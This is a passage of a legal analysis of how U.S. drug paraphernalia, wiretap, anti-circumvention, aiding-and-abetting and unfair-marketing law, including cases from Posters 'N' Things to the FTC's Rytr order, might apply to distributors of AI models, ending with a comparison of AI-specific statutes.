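The ruling is narrow because Flipside challenged the whole ordinance before it was enforced. It could win only by showing that the wording was vague in every application, and its own conduct was plainly covered. The Supreme Court acknowledged that village officials had been confused about which items needed a licence and had relied heavily on police officers' judgment, but it left the question of the paper clips for an actual prosecution. It considered the marketing standard less open to discriminatory enforcement than the design standard, under which officials have to classify goods item by item. Sellers of general products can therefore predict the effect of a marketing rule better than that of a design rule, because they control their own marketing.

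### Posters 'N' Things: likely use and the seller's knowledge

Lana Acty's company ran a shop in Iowa, first called Forbidden Fruit and later World Wide Imports. Officers who searched her premises in 1990 found bongs, roach clips, chemicals for diluting drugs, and advertisements for "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits". A jury convicted her under an earlier version of section 863, which defined drug paraphernalia in the same way, and of more serious drug and money-laundering offences. She received nine years in prison. She argued that "primarily intended" referred to the individual seller's intent, so prosecutors had to prove her own.

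In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "primarily intended" in the federal drug paraphernalia law refers to an item's likely use, not the seller's state of mind. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion relied mostly on the statute's structure. Congress had listed fifteen items as paraphernalia regardless of what a particular seller had in mind, and the eight factors a court may consider mostly concern how people in the community actually use an item. Congress had also based the law on a model act from the Drug Enforcement Administration but left out the parts that dealt with an owner's statements and intent.

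Marketing still counts under this reading, as evidence of what customers are likely to do. Blackmun noted that scales and razor blades are not generally drug equipment, but those in a particular shop may be, "by virtue of the circumstances of their display and sale". The design of items like bongs and freebase kits is enough to make them drug equipment, because their only other uses are contrived, such as his example of a bong used as a flower vase. Copyright law has a similar category for products tailored to infringement.

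Although the statute doesn't mention the seller's state of mind, the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must also prove the seller knew that customers in general are likely to use the items with drugs. The seller need not know what any particular customer will do, or that the goods legally count as paraphernalia. The Court declined to require that the seller's purpose be for customers to use the items with drugs, reasoning that a shopkeeper's purpose is to sell and that the shopkeeper is indifferent to how customers use the items. Under a purpose requirement, a seller of freebase kits could avoid conviction by showing that they did not care how people used them.

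That is close to the opposite of *Cox*, where the Supreme Court held that an indifferent seller's knowledge does not make it liable for a customer's copyright infringement. The two rules are compatible because the paraphernalia definition excludes most goods before knowledge becomes relevant, so general knowledge about freebase kits can create liability only for people who sell them.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two others, agreed with the result but thought a seller's actual intent should also be enough. In his view, a drugstore owner who tells a customer how to take drugs with a drinking straw has sold paraphernalia. Blackmun replied, using a box of paper clips as his example, that one customer's remark to the seller does not change what customers generally do with the product. So under the majority's rule, a single incriminating conversation is much weaker evidence than a shop's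 window display.

### Wiretap devices and the separate ban on advertising

Under 18 U.S.C. 2512, it is a crime to make, possess or sell a device whose design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications, if the person knows or has reason to know this. The maximum sentence is five years. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the one in *Posters 'N' Things*, because it covers a seller who missed what the circumstances made plain. Phone companies, government bodies and their contractors are exempt in the normal course of their work.

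The Justice Department's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, a manual for federal prosecutors, uses the legislative history to show which devices Congress meant to ban in 1968. They include a transmitter shaped like a martini olive and microphones disguised as wristwatches, staplers or cigarette packs. The directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events are lawful, although they too can pick up a distant conversation. The stapler microphone is banned because its disguise makes it useful mainly for listening in secret, so a microphone's legality doesn't depend only on what it can pick up.

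It is a separate offence to advertise a device that section 2512 bans, or to advertise *any other* device in a way that promotes secret interception. According to the Justice Department, which cites a 1974 appeals court decision called *Bast*, the rule on other devices applies even if the device is lawful to sell, and even if the secret recording would be lawful because one party to the conversation consents. So a shop may sell an ordinary voice recorder, but its owner commits a crime by advertising it as a way to bug a colleague's office.

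Prosecutors used all of these provisions against Hammad Akbar, whose company in Lahore sold StealthGenie, a phone app. A buyer who had a few minutes alone with someone else's phone could install the app, then listen to the owner's calls, read their messages, and switch on the microphone to hear conversations within 15 feet. The Justice Department's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App* (2014) lists four charges: conspiracy, selling an interception device, advertising a known interception device, and advertising a device as an interception device. The company's business plan gave the target market as "[s]pousal cheat", meaning people who suspected a partner of cheating. Prosecutors alleged that Akbar and others had made up the testimonials on the website.

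Akbar pleaded guilty in November 2014. Voice of America reported that he was fined $500,000 and ordered to surrender the app's source code, and called the case the first conviction for advertising and selling phone spyware. His prison sentence was the ten days he had already spent in jail. He told the court he had not known he was breaking the law, according to The American Bazaar. In a separate civil case, the judge permanently banned advertising, marketing or selling the app, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently*.

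The next conviction did not come until January 2026, when Bryan Fleming of Michigan pleaded guilty over pcTattletale, a program that recorded everything done on a phone or computer. His case is closer to a dispute about a general tool because, as Anderson (2026) points out in *Michigan man learns the hard way that "catch a cheater" spyware apps*, parents and employers can lawfully use such software in some circumstances. Most of the known evidence against Fleming concerned how he sold it. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, an undercover agent posed as a marketer and received banners from Fleming, one of which read "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman trying to install the program on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. When a real customer worried that her boyfriend would notice the charge on his credit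 card, Fleming offered to bill it as a "generic computer scan".

Fleming was sentenced to a $5,000 fine and supervised release, with no prison beyond the one day he had served. Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether either app was "primarily useful" for secret interception. Investigators had looked at more than 100 stalkerware sites. The Record quotes Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saying that only a handful of companies have faced consequences. The law on these apps is fairly strict, but distributors have faced little practical risk, especially outside the United States.

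### Lock-breaking tools and the three prongs

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue people who supply tools for getting around a digital lock, such as encryption on a film or a password check on a website. Under 17 U.S.C. 1201(a)(2), it is unlawful to supply a technology, service or part of one that meets any of three tests, which lawyers call prongs:

- **Design:** someone designed or produced it primarily to get around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
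- **Limited other purpose:** it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that.
- **Marketing:** the supplier, or someone acting with the supplier, markets it for that use.

The Ninth Circuit decided *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) on the marketing prong. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, so that users' characters advanced without effort. Blizzard, the game's maker, responded with Warden, software that scanned players' computers and disconnected those running such programs. In September 2005 Blizzard banned most Glider users. MDY then reprogrammed Glider to load after Warden's first scan finished, and marketed it as a way to avoid detection.

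Players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, so the Ninth Circuit found MDY not liable for contributory infringement. It still held MDY liable under section 1201(a)(2), because Warden controlled access to the live online game and MDY had marketed Glider as a way to get past it. The court concluded that Congress had created a right against lock-breaking that does not depend on infringement. In an earlier case, the Federal Circuit had held that a lock-breaking tool must at least facilitate infringement. Whether a distributor is liable may therefore depend on where the copyright owner sues.

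In *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc.* (2007), a federal trial court in Los Angeles found that the design and marketing prongs were both likely to be met. RMG sold software that ticket brokers used to make large numbers of requests on Ticketmaster's site. One broker made more than 600,000 in a day. Ticketmaster used CAPTCHA, a test in which the visitor types distorted characters that most programs at the time could not read. The evidence on design was strong, because a former customer testified that RMG's automated "workers" were built to get around the site's security measures. The marketing evidence was an advertisement for "stealth technology" that hid the user's internet address "so you never get blocked by Ticketmaster". It proves less than the court suggested, because it concerns blocked addresses rather than the CAPTCHA.

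The ruling was only a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct until trial. In *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, Goldman objected to the court's separate finding that the same advertisement had probably induced copyright infringement, because the advertisement did not mention infringement. The objection is more persuasive now that the Supreme Court's decision in *Hikma* requires active encouragement of the infringing use. It is weaker against the lock-breaking claim, for which encouraging people to get past the lock is enough.

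The closest example for the limited-purpose prong is a dispute over a free program called bnetd. Volunteers wrote it so that owners of Blizzard's games could play one another without using Blizzard's own server, which checked that each copy was genuine. In 2005 the federal appeals court in St. Louis held that bnetd had only a limited commercial purpose, because its sole purpose was to avoid the restrictions of Blizzard's server. Giving the program away did not protect the volunteers, so a law like this one may also cover people who publish fine-tunes as a hobby.

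### "For tobacco use only"

A common complaint about these laws is that they only lead sellers to choose their words more carefully. The Justice Department notes that cannabis pipes and bongs often carry misleading labels saying they are for tobacco only. Fleming's website also warned customers not to use pcTattletale unlawfully.

Courts have mainly given little weight to labels saying a product is for tobacco. If the legal question is what buyers are likely to do with a bong, the seller's description is one piece of evidence among several, and a use that nobody makes of it doesn't count. In *United States v. 57,261 Items of Drug Paraphernalia* (1989), an importer objected that the government was extending the ban to pipes for "innocent smoking of regular tobacco". The appeals court asked whether the importer knew of a "strong probability" that people would use the pipes with illegal drugs.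 An importer who knows that cannot avoid the ban by printing "tobacco" on the box. In some cases the label counts against the seller, because putting a tobacco notice on something no tobacco smoker buys shows that the seller was aware of the likely illegal use.

Euphemism protects sellers better when their goods have several uses. A shop that sells scales without comment, next to the kitchenware, is very unlikely to be convicted even if drug dealers buy there. The Supreme Court said in *Posters 'N' Things* that applying the statute to scales, razor blades and mirrors might raise more serious concerns about vagueness. It didn't have to resolve them, because Acty's shop sold so much that was clearly paraphernalia. Investigators can sometimes find evidence of intent despite careful public wording, through business plans, support emails and undercover purchases, as they did with StealthGenie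 and pcTattletale. But they need a reason to start looking, and they have less reason to investigate a seller who advertises nothing.

### Applying the tests to a model with no fixed function

Legislatures have borrowed several of these formulas for statutes about AI tools, so it matters how well the older tests work on a model.

The evidence about what a seller tells customers carries over most easily to AI models. A model's page on a hosting site has instructions, descriptions and often sample prompts, which can show the expected use as clearly as a leaflet in a pipe box. Advertising carries over unchanged. Display is less reliable evidence, because software may choose which models appear next to each other on a hosting site, whereas Flipside's staff put the cocaine book beside the pipes themselves. The tags and sample images that the uploader selected are better evidence.

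The test of physical design mostly fails for AI models. A court can tell what a bong is for by looking at it, but the weights of a harmless model look much like those of a harmful one. The closest substitute for physical design is the training data, together with the tests the fine-tuner ran before release. Training a small model only on CAPTCHA images and their solutions is a design decision in the sense Marshall described. The data for a general model trained on much of the internet shows no particular purpose.

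A product's likely use is hard to establish when nobody can observe how people use it. An expert can testify about what a town's pipe buyers do, because police officers and shop staff see them. The publisher of an open-weight model, like everyone else, normally sees only a download count. Anyone can also change what a downloaded model does, while a pipe's function stays the same, so it makes sense to judge each distributor by the version it supplied.

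The ratio of sales works better as a test for companies than for hobbyists. If nine-tenths of an app's revenue comes from one feature that serves an unlawful use, a court can give that as much weight as a head shop's sales figures. A person who has uploaded two free files has no meaningful ratio. It is also hard to judge whether the seller is a legitimate supplier, because model distribution has no established licence comparable to a tobacco dealer's.

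The lock-breaking statute needs the least adaptation because it already covers software, services and parts of products. It would treat three distributors differently even if all their models could solve the CAPTCHA that guards a copyrighted website. The developer of a general vision model that can also read distorted letters meets none of the prongs. Someone who trains a model only on CAPTCHAs probably meets the design prong, and also the limited-purpose prong unless the model has some real use in accessibility or security testing. An app maker that puts the general model in a browser tool and advertises that users will never be blocked risks liability under the marketing prong, even though the model is the same. An add-on file could also count as a "part" under the statute.

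A wiretap-style advertising ban suits general models even better because it punishes only the promotion. A developer could release a speech model that transcribes meetings without worrying about the few people who will use it to eavesdrop, while an app maker would commit the offence as soon as it advertised the same model for secretly transcribing a spouse's calls. The ban is the easiest rule in these statutes for a developer to comply with. If a fine-tuner uploaded an eavesdropping model without describing it, however, a court would have to rely on the model's design and likely use, the two tests that work worst on model weights.

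## Testing for aiding and abetting, and for unlawful marketing

Copyright inducement and the bans on drug paraphernalia, wiretap devices and lock-breaking tools each cover one kind of wrong. But people also use AI models to write phishing emails, imitate a relative's voice on the phone or plan how to break into a company's network. Anyone who wants to hold the distributor responsible for those uses usually has to rely on more general law. They can claim aiding and abetting, which makes a helper liable for the crime or tort they helped with, or argue that the marketing is itself an unlawful business practice.

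### Aiding and abetting in criminal law

Under 18 U.S.C. 2, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. The Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that the helper must take an affirmative act to further the crime and must intend to help bring it about. Even slight help satisfies the first requirement, so most disputes are about intent.

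Justus Rosemond went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer ran off without paying, and one of the sellers fired at him. The two sides disputed who fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond had either used the gun or helped the person who did. The Supreme Court held that taking part in the drug deal did not make him an accomplice to the gun offence unless he had known about the gun early enough to back out. By the same reasoning, someone who tunes a model to write a customer's spam is not an accomplice to the customer's theft of passwords unless they knew of that plan while they could still withdraw.

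A footnote in Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court left open whether a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used" could be an accomplice. This is the question closest to the one a model distributor faces.

The standard account of the intent required for aiding and abetting comes from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", words the Supreme Court repeated in 2025. In Hand's case, Peoni had sold counterfeit banknotes to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey, a stranger to Peoni. Peoni knew that Regno might resell the notes, but the court held that this did not make him an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of them. Counterfeit notes have no lawful use, while a general model has many, so a developer with several distributors between it and the wrongdoer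 has a much stronger defense than Peoni had.

### Aiding and abetting in tort

Section 2 does not let victims sue for damages, and since 1994 the Supreme Court has refused to read civil liability for aiders into federal statutes that don't mention it. Most civil claims against aiders therefore rest on state judge-made law. State courts often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, which makes people liable if they know that someone else's conduct breaches a duty and give "substantial assistance or encouragement" to it.

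The leading case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), came from the federal appeals court in Washington. Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a burglar. She typed the letters and invoices for the goods he sold and kept records of the payments. In 1980 Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had surprised him during a burglary. Hamilton was not there. The court held her liable for the killing because she knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable result of such a crime.

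Three elements came out of the case:

1. The person whom the defendant helps commits a wrong that causes injury.
2. The defendant is generally aware, while helping, of having a role in an illegal or tortious activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, the court weighed the nature of the wrong, the amount and kind of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton's tasks were each ordinary secretarial work, but together they became substantial assistance because she did them for five years for one man whose income had no innocent explanation.

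### Sugar for stills, morphine by post

Suppliers who deal with customers at arm's length are harder to classify than Hamilton. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s show the range of such suppliers. Both were about conspiracy, which requires an agreement, but courts also use them to decide when a supplier has aided and abetted.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), dealers had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York, and some dealers knew what the goods were for. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal of their convictions because the evidence did not show that they knew of any conspiracy among the distillers. This ruling is narrower than people often think. The broader idea that a seller must in some sense promote the buyer's venture and "make it his own" comes from Judge Hand's opinion in the court below.

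*Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) had the opposite outcome. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people who was supplying addicts. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By the end, Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times that rate. The company kept offering bulk discounts and pressing for sales.

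Knowledge was only part of the proof against Direct Sales. Morphine was a restricted drug, and no lawful practice could explain the quantity sold. The sales to Tate went on for years, and the company had ignored an official warning and encouraged him to buy more. Justice Wiley Rutledge called this conduct "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". He also wrote that the case against a seller of restricted goods requires less additional evidence than the case against a seller of sugar, because restricted goods are inherently capable of harm.

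Most AI models are closer to sugar than to the morphine in *Direct Sales*, since anyone may lawfully buy or download them. The case's reasoning about quantities carries over best, at least to a hosted service, whose operator can see that one account has generated 50,000 messages claiming to come from a bank's "security department".

### Twitter v. Taamneh

On January 1, 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for Islamic State. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under the Antiterrorism Act, which Congress had extended to aiders and abettors in 2016 with *Halberstam* as the legal framework. The family alleged that the group had recruited and raised money on the platforms for years, that recommendation systems had steered its posts to likely sympathisers, and that the companies knew. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme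 Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* adds that the companies allegedly did little to prevent it. The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the group.

In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. According to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that Islamic State had used the same service as everyone else, and that the recommendation systems treated its posts like any other content. The family had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms to plan the attack, or specified how much money Google had shared. The remaining allegation was that the companies had failed to remove users, but they had no general duty to remove them.

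Thomas described facts that might have changed the result. A platform could be liable if it deliberately selected one terrorist group's content for promotion. A supplier of routine services could be liable if it provided them to a terrorist group in an unusual way, or if its products were so dangerous that selling them to such a group would itself be culpable. This last possibility could matter for a model built to help design pathogens, if the seller knew who was buying it.

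According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress had told courts to use *Halberstam*, and the justices in effect rewrote the statute with a new standard. The criticism is fair as to the formula, because general awareness and knowing, substantial help would have been enough for liability in 1983. Hamilton would lose under either standard. The difference matters for businesses that serve millions of strangers, and in those cases a state court could still choose the older formula, since *Taamneh* interprets a federal statute.

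A hosted language model that writes a fraudster's script also gives more help than Twitter did by carrying messages the terrorists had written. Under the Court's approach, a strong showing of assistance lowers the showing of intent a plaintiff needs, and vice versa. The plaintiff still needs some evidence of culpable intent, and a model that answers every customer in the same way provides very little.

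### Smith & Wesson and the marketing of guns to cartels

Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, yet criminals there have large numbers of American guns. In 2021 its government sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor. A federal statute bars most suits against gunmakers over crimes that other people commit with their products, but a suit can proceed if the company knowingly violated a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of firearms (quoted in Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). Mexico tried to use this exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers.

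The complaint mainly alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew to be rogues, put no controls on those dealers' sales, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels. An appeals court had found the complaint sufficient and compared the manufacturers to Direct Sales.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on June 5, 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that a company does not aid and abet "some bad actors" merely by knowing that they misuse its products, even if it could do more to reduce their crimes (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted. The manufacturers also sold to independent wholesalers, not to the dealers, so they were a step further from the crime than Direct Sales, which had sold directly to Tate. The missing controls were omissions, and SCOTUSblog reports that Kagan found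 the complaint alleged "indifference" rather than the "assistance" the law required.

A plaintiff who doesn't name individual crimes can still succeed, but must allege more about the defendant. Mexico News Daily's *US Supreme Court throws out Mexican lawsuit against gunmakers* quotes Kagan's requirement of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". She gave *Direct Sales* as an example of a supplier that met that requirement.

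Mexico's marketing allegations look the most like evidence of purpose, but Kagan addressed them the most briefly. The complaint named three Colt pistols, the Super El Jefe, the Super El Grito and the Emiliano Zapata 1911, the last engraved with a saying associated with the Mexican revolutionary. A gunman allegedly used a Zapata pistol to murder the journalist Miroslava Breach in 2017. Mexico also objected to "military style" rifles and to serial numbers that criminals could easily remove. Kagan wrote that these allegations "add nothing of consequence". She reasoned that many ordinary Americans buy such rifles lawfully, that Spanish names and Mexican history may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans, and that federal law doesn't require serial numbers to be impossible to remove.

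The allegations failed partly because an advertisement for an El Jefe pistol reaches collectors as well as cartel members. StreamCast, by contrast, had aimed its advertising at former Napster users. An AI distributor that advertises a model with "no refusals" could similarly argue that novelists and security researchers also dislike refusals. That argument would be harder to make if the distributor had posted the advertisement in a forum for credit card thieves.

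Mexico's marketing theory also did not match the crime Mexico had to prove. The manufacturers were accused of helping dealers make illegal sales, but an attractive pistol raises demand at law-abiding and lawbreaking dealers alike. An advertisement telling buyers which dealers skip the required paperwork would have helped with the illegal sales themselves. Anyone basing a claim on an AI company's marketing should likewise check that it encourages the particular wrong the user committed.

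### Tornado Cash and writing code

The closest criminal case about software concerns Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Mixers pool deposits from many people and let each withdraw to a new address, which makes it hard to trace who paid whom. People use them both for lawful privacy and to hide stolen money.

Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, with three conspiracies. On August 6, 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports that the jury deadlocked on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The Justice Department's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* describes evidence that Tornado Cash advertised untraceable and anonymous transactions, that its founders paid for infrastructure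 and took more than $12 million in profits, and that Storm kept the service going after the FBI had publicly attributed one large theft to North Korean hackers. Most of this evidence shows knowledge and profit. Advertising privacy is lawful, and the split verdict may reflect jurors' doubts about whether Storm wanted to help launderers.

Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency industry meeting that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He explained in *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* that a person who contributes code to an open-source project is not criminally liable without specific intent to assist a crime. He said the department would also stop approving new money transmitting charges of one type where the software is truly decentralised and only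 the user controls the funds. His statement about intent restates existing law, but the limit on charges is a policy that the department can change, and it left Storm's prosecution in place.

Storm's lawyers told the judge that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* might affect the case. Prosecutors answered that Cox had discouraged infringement, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). They said Storm had told theft victims that he had little control over the service, although he and his partners had made more than 250 changes to its infrastructure. They also said the partners had discussed workable safeguards and decided against them. After *Smith & Wesson*, the rejected safeguards are weak evidence on their own. Lying to victims is stronger evidence because it is an affirmative act that could help thieves keep what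 they stole.

Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025, and the judge had still not ruled by late August 2026. That month, The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that the retrial on the two deadlocked charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison, had moved to April 26, 2027. Until then, the case gives little guidance on whether publishing code is enough for liability. The founders also ran a continuing business around the code, as an AI app maker does, which is much more than uploading weights and never touching them again.

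### Remington and liability for the marketing itself

On December 14, 2012, a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a rifle sold under Remington's Bushmaster brand. His mother had bought the rifle lawfully. Families of nine victims and a surviving teacher sued, arguing that Remington's advertising was unlawful regardless of what the company intended. They could not plausibly claim that Remington had intended to help the gunman.

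The families relied on Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection statute. Remington's advertisements had shown the rifle with slogans such as "Forces of opposition, bow down". The families argued that the company was marketing the rifle to civilians for military-style attacks on their enemies. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court voted four to three to let this claim go ahead. It held that the trade practices act counted as a statute applicable to the marketing of firearms, so the claim fell within the same exception to gunmakers' immunity that Mexico later failed to use.

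Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertisements were unlawful or contributed to the shooting. The Connecticut court had warned that proving a causal link could be very hard. The families would have had to show that Remington's advertising influenced how the gunman used a rifle that his mother had bought.

The legal basis is also uncertain in gun cases, because *Smith & Wesson* did not decide whether a general consumer statute fits the exception to the industry's immunity. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* and the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* both conclude that the ruling leaves room for other claims. That uncertainty doesn't affect AI distributors, because the immunity covers only the firearms industry. A plaintiff can sue them directly under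 a state consumer protection statute, as officials have done with nudify sites.

### The FTC's case against Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a similar ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. It can also pursue a company that gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The idea goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold shops underwear with false wool labels. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't, and the Court held the company responsible for supplying the means of the fraud.

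In September 2024 the FTC applied this theory to Rytr, a writing assistant with 43 kinds of output, including emails, blogs, story plots and "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review from a delighted owner whose dog had a shinier coat and shed less. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another more than 83,000 for moving and packing services. The FTC alleged that the review feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews.

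Rytr settled, agreeing not to offer any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The order became final in December 2024 over the dissents of two of the five commissioners. One dissenter, Ferguson (2024), objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He accepted that the FTC can pursue products with no reasonable lawful use, such as the punch boards that manufacturers once made for illegal lotteries in shops. For a product with mixed uses, he would require proof that the supplier knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it to break the law.

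Ferguson later became chairman, and on December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside by two votes to none. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the theory works, and finds that Rytr's fits none of them:

- **Deceptive marketing material:** the supplier gives sellers misleading material to pass on. Rytr made no such material itself, and the complaint did not allege that customers had done so with its tool.
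- **Inherently deceptive products:** the complaint itself acknowledged that a user could get an editable first draft of an honest review.
- **Knowledge:** the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint gave high numbers of reviews but did not allege that Rytr knew anyone had published them or used them unlawfully.

The FTC also found no adequate case that the tool was unfair to consumers. It concluded that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's 2025 executive order on AI and the White House's AI Action Plan.

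The original case did not include a single published fake review, which was a serious gap. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, since a pencil does not make up details such as a dog's shiny coat. The 39,200 reviews of replica goods look much like Tate's morphine, because no honest shopper needs that many. A complaint could have met Ferguson's own test if it had shown that those reviews were posted on a shopping site and that Rytr had looked at the account. Rytr consented to both orders, so no court has ruled on either, and the reversal partly reflects the policy of one administration. A later commission could return to the theory.

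### Choosing a theory against an AI distributor

Suppose that a gang clones a young man's voice and uses it to trick his grandmother into sending $9,000, and she sues the company whose service made the recording. Her claim for aiding and abetting would be strongest if, as in *Direct Sales*, the company knew what this particular customer was doing and helped it. For example, the company might have received complaints naming the gang's account, seen its scripts, and given it a discount or helped make the voice more convincing. If she can show only that the company knew fraudsters used its service, the claim will probably fail under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, though a state court might accept knowledge of the particular fraud together with continued service. A federal prosecutor would need similar facts and would have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

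An unfair marketing claim suits a case in which the company had never heard of the gang but had advertised that its voices "fool anyone's family". The grandmother would have to prove that her state lets someone who was never the company's customer sue, and that the advertisement contributed to her loss, but not that the company wanted this fraud to happen. The advertisement's contribution would be easier to prove than it was for the Sandy Hook families if the gang's sign-up records show that it arrived through that advertisement. Remington's insurers paid those families without a trial, so their case gives limited guidance on what a jury would accept.

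She cannot use the FTC's theory herself, because only the agency can enforce section 5. The theory does require less proof about the supplier's state of mind than the others. Even on the narrower view the FTC took in 2025, it is enough that the supplier had reason to know of a customer's deception, even if it did not want the deception to happen. The theory would cover a voice service that ignored obvious signs of deception in its own logs.

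If the gang had instead downloaded open weights from someone who published them without comment, all of these claims would be weak. The publisher would have had no dealings with the gang, run no advertisements and kept no logs. The grandmother would be left to argue that the model is good for little except impersonating people without their consent, and she would have to prove that from the model itself.

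## Checking the statutes written for AI tools

Several legislatures have written rules specifically for AI tools, so victims and prosecutors need not rely on laws made for products such as tape recorders and pistols. A distributor can break some of these statutes before any user does anything wrong. Most are purpose rules, worded much like the older bans on drug pipes, wiretap devices and lock-breaking tools. Minnesota instead adopted a capability rule against nudification, the use of software to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. xAI, the company behind the chatbot and image generator Grok, has sued to block the rule.

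The table compares seven measures by what a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove.

| Measure | What triggers liability | Mental state | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developing or distributing an AI system to produce child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Sole intent | Developers and distributors with business or users in Texas | $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured | In force since January 1, 2026 |
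| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Supplying a tool for producing people's voices or likenesses without permission | Depends on the tool's "primary purpose or function" | Anyone who makes the tool available | Damages and the violator's profits | In force since July 1, 2024 |
| NO FAKES bill (US Congress) | Supplying a product for making unauthorised replicas of particular people | Depends on design, marketing or lack of other uses | Suppliers of the product | Damages | Not enacted |
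| UK image-generator offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Depends on what someone made or adapted it for | Makers, holders and suppliers | Five years in prison | In the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025 |
| California AB 621 | Helping others make or spread sexual deepfakes | Knowledge or recklessness | People and companies that assist | $250,000 in damages for malicious conduct | In force since January 1, 2026 |
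| EU AI Act amendment | Supplying a system meant for sexual deepfakes or child abuse images, or one without reasonable safeguards against them | Purpose or missing safeguards | Suppliers and professional users | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Agreed in May 2026, with a start date of December 2, 2026 |
| Minnesota section 325E.91 | Allowing a user to nudify an image, or advertising a service that does so | None stated | Whoever owns or controls the service; for advertising, anyone | $500,000 for each access, download or use, plus damages | In force from August 1, 2026; paused on October 2 |

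### What "sole intent" lets through

According to the code published by the Texas Legislature, the Texas Act applies to anyone who advertises or does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. A hobbyist abroad whose fine-tuned model has users in Houston could therefore be subject to it.

Its prohibitions are much narrower. According to the law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, nobody may develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing or distributing child pornography or sexual deepfakes. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* also forbids developing or deploying a system "with the sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. The Act's ban on discrimination requires intent to discriminate, but not sole intent. Courts usually assume that such differences in wording are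 deliberate, so a Texas court can't easily read "sole" as "main".

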